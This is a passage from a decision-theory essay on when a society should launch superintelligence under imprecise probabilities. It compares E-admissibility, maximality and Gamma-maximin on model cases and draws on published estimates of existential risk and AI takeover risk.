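This can happen even if the assessors are careful. Each year's technology might be more powerful than the last, so researchers keep having to start again. In that case, waiting isn't making the transition safer, and the society should have launched at the beginning, with an 80% chance of survival. If it launches after 30 years, still at a 20% risk, its chance of survival is 78% at the lower hazard and 59% at the higher.

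A less extreme error is harder to notice. Suppose that at every review the government estimates the current risk at 5% and expects progress to resume. The rule then permits either launching or waiting another year, so the society may never launch even if every government follows the rule.

The remedy is to treat the earlier forecasts as evidence. If assessors predicted that ten years of work would reduce the risk from 20% to 7.4%, and it is still 20%, the society should take more seriously the possibility that λ is well below 0.1. Once the credal set includes a function on which the hazard is 1% and λ is 0.04 or less, launching at a 20% risk is permitted. Launching is not required while the set still contains a function that assigns probability 1 to λ being 0.1, and no number of disappointing reviews will remove that function.

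### A cautious rule that drifts

In case 1, Gamma-maximin recommends the same date at every review, because the worst hazard is always 1%. It behaves very differently when the society is undecided between the hostile world and the hard transition. It first recommends a delay of 18.4 years, and the next table shows what it recommends at later reviews if the society is still waiting.

| Year of the review | Launch date the rule now picks | Lowest chance of survival from then on |
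|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 37% |
| 10 | 24.9 | 45% |
| 20 | 32.0 | 52% |
| 50 | 56.4 | 70% |
| 100 | 102.3 | 88% |

The recommended launch date keeps moving later. By year 10, the society has survived ten dangerous years, and those years no longer count against waiting in a hostile world. A hard transition is again the worse possibility for an early launch, so under the rule the society prepares longer. If it applied the rule afresh every year, it would postpone for a little over 140 years. Judged from the start, that plan gives an 82% chance of survival if the transition is hard and less than 0.1% if the world is hostile. Reapplying the cautious rule each year therefore reduces the guaranteed chance of survival from 37% under the original date to less than 0.1%.

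In this example too, a society that applies E-admissibility year by year can reach a delay that the rule forbids when judged from the start. The 18.4-year delay is not E-admissible at the start, but each year the society may wait, because waiting is best if the transition is hard. After 18.4 years it may launch, because launching at once is best if the world is hostile. Deciding each year does no harm in case 1, since every date the society can reach this way is best on some function.

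### Judging a way of choosing

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, *Theory and Decision*, 2025) considers the more general problem of what a decision rule recommends when the decision is about how to decide. A picking strategy names one option for every decision a person might face, like the instructions an investor leaves with a stockbroker before knowing what will be for sale. Given a view about which decisions are likely to come up, one can calculate a strategy's expected value and apply a decision rule to strategies as one would to launch dates.

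Pettigrew and colleagues think a rule can't be correct if it rejects every strategy that follows it. They cite David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine and rates itself unacceptable, so its readers could hardly trust it completely. Maximizing expected value with a precise probability passes this test, at least if the options chosen don't affect which state is true.

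Gamma-maximin can fail it. Their example is a version of Ellsberg's urn with black balls instead of blue marbles. A person will face one of two choices and thinks each is equally likely.

| Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Choice 1: bet on black, with £1 added | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Choice 2: bet on black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Choice 2: bet on red or yellow, with £1 added | £11 | £1 | £11 |

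Under gamma-maximin, a person bets on red in choice 1 and on black or yellow in choice 2, because these bets have known odds. Before the person knows which choice is coming, this strategy has an expected payoff of £5 whatever colour comes up, compared with £6 for taking the other bet each time. A person following gamma-maximin would therefore prefer the second strategy at that point, even though it violates gamma-maximin in both choices.

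The result depends on which decisions the person expects to face. If choice 1 had only a 10% chance of coming up, Gamma-maximin would permit the strategy of following its own picks. Pettigrew and colleagues reply to this kind of defence with results that cover a wide class of cases. Suppose the person has a precise probability for which decision will arise, spread over so many decisions that exact ties for best have zero probability. Gamma-maximin then permits only strategies that follow a single probability function across all the decisions, and its own picks often don't do this.

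E-admissibility does better. If the person's views about the world and about the coming decisions fit together in the right way, there is always a strategy that is E-admissible as a whole and makes an E-admissible choice at each decision. But many strategies that make E-admissible choices at each decision are not E-admissible as a whole. In the urn example, both options are E-admissible in each choice. The bet on red is best only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and the bet on black or yellow is best only if that probability is at least 13/30. No probability function meets both conditions, so the strategy of making those two bets is not E-admissible.

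The general result needs an assumption called complete independence: every function in the credal set must treat which decision arises as independent of the state of the world. Under this assumption, a strategy is E-admissible only if, according to some single function in the set, it is certain to pick a best option whichever decision arises. If the assumption fails, the strategy must still follow a single function, but one that covers both the world and the decisions and is updated on whichever decision arises. Maximality is more lenient, and needs the same further conditions as Gamma-maximin before it permits only single-function strategies.

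The society in case 1 may be in this position over the rival state's help, which would add two percentage points to a launch in year 10. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether the rival will offer help, and an offer would be no evidence about the hazard. It plans to accept the help if offered and otherwise to launch in year 25. Each choice is permitted on its own. But on any function that makes year 25 the best date without help, the society does better to refuse the help. A society that would otherwise launch in year 15 should accept it. E-admissibility therefore permits the society to plan for year 25 and refuse any offer, or to plan for year 15 and accept one, but not to plan for year 25 and accept one.

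### Coordination and its rivals

Someone who liked credal sets because they seemed to leave each decision free may be disappointed to have to act as if they had one precise probability. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that this shows the value of coordinating how one settles choices between noncomparable options, not that E-admissibility defeats itself. A reason that applies to whole strategies need not apply to the separate options within them.

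They also raise a doubt about this value. The rival either makes its offer or doesn't, so the society will face only one of the two situations, and it isn't obvious why its choice there should fit with what it would have done in the other. The doubt has less force for yearly reviews, because the society actually makes both choices. It buys the programme and then chooses a date, and it loses 0.1 points if the two choices don't fit together.

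Permissive expected-utility theory, which Carr's position allows, requires a person to have one precise probability, though the evidence may permit several. Such a person would make the same choices as someone who had a credal set and coordinated perfectly. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far the credal-set view differs from this theory, but they point to a difference in judgement. A person with a credal set regards some options as noncomparable, which nobody with a precise probability does. They follow one function to coordinate their choices, without taking it to be their real opinion.

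Coordination also rules out some ways of leaving the decision open. A society that chooses at random among the permitted options at each review usually fails the test, because it follows no single function. A society also generally fails if it assigns definite odds to what its later governments will choose and treats those odds as its way of deciding.

### Settling the plan now or deciding each year

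The examples seem to favour choosing a whole plan at the outset. A society that did so would not buy a programme and then ignore it, or extend its delay from 18 years to 140 by following Gamma-maximin. A plan that fixes the hazard every review will use, and lets the date follow from it, is better than one that fixes the date, because a fixed date takes no account of what the society learns.

If the society uses a hazard of 0.31% a year, for example, and the transition risk falls by about a tenth each year, it should launch when the risk reaches 3%, which takes about 19 years in case 1. If the risk falls faster than expected, it should launch sooner. If the risk is still 20% at each review, and the society concludes from this that λ is only 0.01, the stopping risk rises to about 24% and it should launch at once. This resembles Moss's and Lennertz's proposals to act on one probability, except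 that the society must keep to its choice through all the reviews.

Separability still counts against such a plan. Suppose that after 7.9 years two societies have the same safety programme, but one bought it and the other received it as a gift from an ally. They face the same hazard and transition risk, and the programme will have the same effect for both from year 20. E-admissibility permits the society that received the gift to launch now. If the other has to wait because launching would waste the money it spent, it seems to be reasoning from a sunk cost.

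A defender of plans can argue that the purchase shows which hazard the society had decided to work with, and that a society which keeps changing that figure will keep buying things it doesn't use. This is a good reason not to change the figure casually, but a weaker reason to keep it once a government has sincerely changed its mind. By then the 0.1 points are lost whatever it does, and if the hazard is 1%, following the old plan and waiting until year 23.1 would lower the chance of survival by about six points.

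## Does a wide permitted range give guidance?

In case 2, E-admissibility permits every delay from zero to about 118 years. A government seeking advice might reasonably feel that it had learned nothing from this answer. Whether the range gives guidance depends on what it excludes, especially whether it excludes the two simplest policies, launching now and never launching.

### Tests for "now" and "never"

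Suppose the society knows only a lowest and a highest value for each of μ, λ and p0, and its credal set contains every distribution over the combinations. Launching now is best in a given state if the initial risk is no higher than the stopping risk, μ/(λ + μ). The stopping risk rises with the hazard and falls with the rate of safety progress, so the state most favourable to an immediate launch has the highest μ, the lowest λ and the lowest p0. E-admissibility excludes launching now only if

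lowest p0 > highest μ / (lowest λ + highest μ).

When this holds, a short wait raises the survival probability in every state, so maximality excludes launching now as well.

In case 1, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. The initial risk is 20%, so the society has to wait. In case 2, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.03, or one-third, while the lowest initial risk is 10%, so the society may launch today.

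Both rules exclude permanent delay if the lowest μ is above zero and a launch has some chance of success in every state, because a constant hazard above zero eventually destroys a society that waits forever. Both cases meet these conditions. If the set included a hazard of exactly zero, another year of safety work would always help under the probability function that assigns that hazard probability 1, and the range of permitted delays would have no upper limit.

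A society can limit the wait even if it knows nothing about λ. Launching now gives a survival probability of 1 − p0. Waiting T years gives at most exp(−μT), even if safety work removes the transition risk entirely. So no delay longer than ln[1/(1 − p0)]/μ can be best. With μ = 0.001, the limit is 223 years for an initial risk of 20% and 693 years for one of 50%. These limits are loose, but they rule out a thousand-year moratorium.

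The range gives more guidance when the society states it as a level of risk instead of a date. In case 2, the society may not launch while it is sure the current transition risk is above one-third, and it must launch once it is sure the risk is below 0.5%.

### How wide the range is

If only the hazard is uncertain, the width of the range is the best delay at the lowest hazard minus the best delay at the highest. The initial risk cancels out, provided that neither delay is zero. When μ is small beside λ, the width is approximately

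(1/λ) · ln(highest μ / lowest μ).

If λ = 0.1 and the highest hazard is ten times the lowest, this approximation gives a range of 23 years. The exact range in case 1 is 22 years. Halving the ratio of highest to lowest hazard shortens the range by only about seven years.

The rate of safety progress has a larger effect. If the initial risk is 50% and the hazard lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the range is 11 years wide at λ = 0.2 and 97 years at λ = 0.02. When safety work is slow, even modest disagreement about the hazard permits very different dates.

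### The objection that almost everything is permitted

A critic could object that the intervals in cases 1 and 2 are much too narrow, and that a credal set that reflected our real uncertainty would permit nearly every date. Mogensen (2019) makes a similar argument about charity in *Maximal cluelessness*, comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that bed nets save a young child's life for about $4,500, so bed nets seem clearly the better choice.

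The choice looks harder once we count the indirect effects. Saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these changes might slightly alter the risk of human extinction, and if the long-run future matters enough, a tiny change in that risk outweighs the lives saved directly. Mogensen thinks the evidence is so ambiguous that a reasonable credal set contains at least one probability function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Maximality then permits giving to either charity.

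Binder's formula avoids this problem by treating every successful transition as equally good. But a society might suspect that the launch date also affects how good the future is. Suppose that on one function in case 1, each year of delay makes a successful future 0.1% better, perhaps because wiser institutions would be in charge. If that function also puts the hazard at 0.1% a year, the two effects cancel. More safety work then always helps, so the range has no upper limit. An improvement of about 1% a decade is not far-fetched, and nobody has good evidence against it.

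The lower limit in case 1 is harder to remove. Even with a hazard of 1% a year, launching now would be best only if each year of delay reduced the value of success by at least 1.5%.

Critics in online discussions of maximality say that it permits almost everything once the credal set is wide enough to represent serious ignorance. In the comment thread *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant makes the related argument that a forecaster who reports "10% to 40%" should either combine the analysis into one number or explain which conditions lead to each end of the range. Another participant replies that this is an objection to imprecise beliefs, not to maximality. That reply seems right, and it applies equally to the timing problem. If the society has a good reason to prefer a delay of 20 years to one of 60, but maximality permits both, the fault lies in the credal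 set for leaving that reason out.

Mogensen considers whether E-admissibility, which he calls the liberal rule, would be less permissive. If bed nets are harmful on some probability function because they increase the population, family planning programmes might do even more good than Make-A-Wish on that function. If there is an alternative like this for every function that counts against bed nets, Make-A-Wish is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives always exist, since many programmes that look sensible fail or backfire.

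In cases 1 and 2, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same dates, so changing the rule doesn't help, but adding an option can. The probability functions in case 1 that favour an early launch do so because they assign a high probability to other catastrophes, and a society that believes these are likely could also try to prevent them directly. Suppose it could halve the hazard at no cost. If the hazard would otherwise be 1% a year, launching at 7.9 years gives an 84.0% chance of survival, whereas halving the hazard and waiting 14.4 years gives 88.6%. The permitted delays now run from 14.4 to 36.9 years, which is no narrower a range, but the society can no longer cite engineered pandemics as a reason to launch in year 8 while neglecting its pandemic defences.

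### Which functions belong in the set

The objection is strongest if the set has to contain every function that the evidence doesn't refute. Mogensen discusses a version of this requirement, the philosopher Roger White's Chance Grounding Thesis, on which a person's probabilities should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. He accepts a counterexample from Joyce. Someone draws a coin with a black side and a grey side at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a counterpart with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing grey could be anything, but the symmetry of the urn makes one-half the right probability.

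Mogensen admits he can't prove that anyone's probabilities must be as spread out as his argument needs. Philosophers have no workable account of how a credal set should depend on evidence, and people can't always tell what their evidence is. He relies on an intuition he finds forceful and widely shared, and he thinks those who deny it bear the burden of proof.

A modest restriction on the set can greatly narrow the permitted range. Suppose the society in case 2 has a middle estimate of μ = 0.003, λ = 0.1 and p0 = 0.2, and requires every function in its set to give this estimate a probability of at least one-half. The remaining probability can go to any combination of inputs in the original intervals. Delays shorter than about 7 years or longer than about 53 are then no longer permitted, although the society still treats all those combinations as possible. If the minimum probability is only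 one-fifth, launching now is permitted again and the upper limit is about 93 years.

The society would have to defend both the middle estimate and the minimum probability, and Carr's complaint about exact endpoints applies to each. Still, "at least half" is a weaker claim than a precise probability and is enough to rule out an immediate launch and a century's wait.

### When silence is the right verdict

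Perhaps a decision rule should permit almost any delay when the evidence barely narrows down the hazard. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise probabilities, treats suspension of judgment as the key feature of indeterminate belief and distinguishes it from distrust of exact numbers. On this view, a society that has suspended judgment between a hazard of 0.1% and one of 1% should expect its decision rule to permit a wide range of delays. Choosing a narrower set of probabilities because the wide one gives little guidance would let the wish for an answer determine what counts as evidence.

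Mogensen is less comfortable with this. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, and says only that he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are. He also claims only that nobody has shown maximality to be wrong. One can therefore reverse his argument and say that if it is obvious that the society shouldn't wait 117 years, either maximality is wrong or the set is too wide.

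But intuitions about an unprecedented event may not deserve this much trust. We have some experience of choosing charities but none of choosing when to launch superintelligence. Someone who finds a 117-year wait absurd may be reacting to its unfamiliarity, or assuming without argument that safety progress will be fast.

Even a range that doesn't help a society choose a date can affect policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without deciding to make it permanent. A society whose credal set excludes "never" has a reason to write an expiry date or a target level of risk into any moratorium. A very long pause can still be permitted, as a century's wait is in case 2. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, still seem to favour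 building superintelligence eventually.

### What published estimates permit

Published estimates of the danger from AI differ even more widely than the 10% to 50% in case 2. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion. The paper attributes much of this gap to self-selection among attendees, and some to differences in wording and timing.

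Individual experts are further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 50% from Holden Karnofsky and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that people mean different things by the word. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts Yampolskiy's estimate at 99% and describes Yann LeCun's as effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. That is a reason not to treat every expert's estimate equally when choosing the credal set, though it doesn't show which estimates are wrong.

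These figures concern the risk from AI whenever it arrives, after whatever safety work people have done by then, and they allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, so none of them is an estimate of p0. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% could consistently think that launching today would carry a risk of 50%, so the figures are more likely to understate p0 than to overstate it.

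Estimates of the background hazard are scarcer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they revised in April 2026, report that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about 5%, of which roughly 3 percentage points came from AI. The remaining 2 points amount to a hazard of about 0.03% a year. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the total existential risk over a century at one in six and the part from AI at about one in ten. The remainder amounts to about 0.07% a year. Both hazards are below the 0.1% in the running example. (Ord's figure is higher partly because it includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction.)

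No published estimate of λ seems to exist. The closest substitute is in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under a plan with ten years for safety work and at 75% with almost no effort. If the ten years accounted for the whole difference, λ would be about 0.24. But the first plan also requires strong international cooperation, heavy investment and a slow increase in AI capabilities, so 0.24 probably overstates the effect of delay alone.

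The next table uses a hazard range of 0.03% to 0.07% a year, with the published figures as rough stand-ins for p0. The values of λ are assumptions.

| Initial risks in the set | Permitted delays if λ = 0.1 | Permitted delays if λ is from 0.02 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% only | 19.7 to 28.2 years | 13.3 to 60.9 years |
| 5% to 20% | 19.7 to 42.0 years | 13.3 to 130 years |
| 5% to 50% | 19.7 to 51.2 years | 13.3 to 176 years |
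| 5% to 99% | 19.7 to 58.0 years | 13.3 to 210 years |
| Almost zero to 99% | now to 58.0 years | now to 210 years |

The ranges are wide, but the first four rows all exclude launching now. People who put the initial risk at 5% and people who put it at 99% could therefore agree to wait at least 13 years, provided they also accept these hazards and think that λ is between 0.02 and 0.2. If λ might be as high as 0.3, they could agree on only about 10 years, because fast progress finishes the safety work sooner. If λ might be as low as 0.013, they could not agree to wait at all, because waiting would then achieve too little to justify even a hazard of 0.07%. The agreement would also fail if the set included initial risks below about 3.4%, and LeCun's estimate is well below that.

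The rate at which safety work reduces the risk, λ, widens the range more than any other input, and nobody has estimated it. With λ fixed at 0.1, raising the initial risk from 5% to 99% adds about 30 years to the best delay, and moving from the higher hazard to the lower adds about eight. With an initial risk of 20% and a hazard of 0.05%, lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.02 adds 83 years. A survey asking experts how much a decade of safety work would reduce the risk might therefore do more to settle the date of the transition than further debate about p(doom), where public discussion of AI risk concentrates.

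### What could narrow the range

The same is true of case 2. The next table gives the permitted range if the society learned the exact value of one input and nothing about the others:

| What the society learns | Permitted delays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | now to 117.6 years |
| The initial risk is 20% | now to 71.8 years |
| The hazard is 0.3% a year | now to 67.2 years |
| λ is 0.1 | 1.0 to 39.2 years |

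A society learns very little about the hazard by waiting. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the hazard is 0.1% a year and 90% if it is 1%, so ten quiet years favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.09. A quiet century favours it by a factor of about 2.5. Reaching a factor of ten would take 256 quiet years, which is longer than any permitted delay in case 2.

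Near misses would be more informative, because they happen more often. If the society knew that there were on average fifty near misses for each background catastrophe, ten years without a near miss would favour the lower hazard by a factor of 90. But nobody knows the ratio, and people disagree about what counts as a near miss.

Tests can reveal more about the transition risk. In Bostrom's model, one pass favours a risk of 5% over a risk of 50% by a factor of 1.9, and five passes favour it by a factor of about 25, if the tests are independent and the system doesn't change between them. Each pass favours 10% over 20% by a factor of only 1.125, so reaching a factor of ten takes about twenty passes. But even one such pass is stronger evidence about the transition risk than ten years of survival is about the hazard.

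Estimating λ requires repeated tests over time. If the risk starts at 20%, after five years it will be about 18% with λ = 0.02 and 7% with λ = 0.2. It would typically take forty or fifty tests of the same kind to distinguish these values with a likelihood ratio of ten. These tests would measure only past progress, but the best date depends on future progress.

How much the society learns also depends on when it waits, since researchers can study a finished system directly. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability for superintelligence and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment. A society that followed this advice might learn more about p and λ in two years than in the previous ten. But it would also rely on everyone who had the system not to deploy it during the pause, and Bostrom says that developers' leads over their competitors are currently only a few months.

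### Disagreement about values

People would still disagree somewhat about the date even if they all knew μ, λ and p0 exactly. Someone who cares only about people now alive might replace the 0.1% hazard in the running example with Bostrom's 2.5% yearly mortality. The stopping risk would then rise to 0.025/0.125, or 20%. This equals the initial risk, so the best delay in Binder's formula would fall from 30 years to zero.

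If a society gives weight both to humanity's survival and to the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch, the best delay is intermediate. It is 21 years if present people get a tenth of the total weight and six years if they get half. Giving present people even a small weight can therefore change the best delay as much as a large disagreement about the hazard can.

People alive now don't all have the same interests either. With the same initial risk and rate of progress, someone who expects to live another 60 years would do best to wait about three years, while someone who expects to live another ten would do best to launch immediately. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer earlier launch dates, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would tend to shorten the wait.

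Never launching can become an option again if the benefits are modeled differently. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer never to develop transformative AI if the risk can't be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if wellbeing can increase without limit as people get richer. Binder's formula excludes permanent delay because it assumes that a successful transition ends the background hazard, a benefit that doesn't depend on how much people value wealth.

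These differences shouldn't go into the credal set. If one planner wants to wait 30 years for humanity's sake and another wants to launch now for the sake of people already alive, reporting the range as "now to 30 years" suggests that more research could narrow it. But safety tests won't settle how much an 80-year-old's remaining life should count against the survival of future generations. A government would do better to ask its experts for a separate range under each set of values, and then choose between those values itself.
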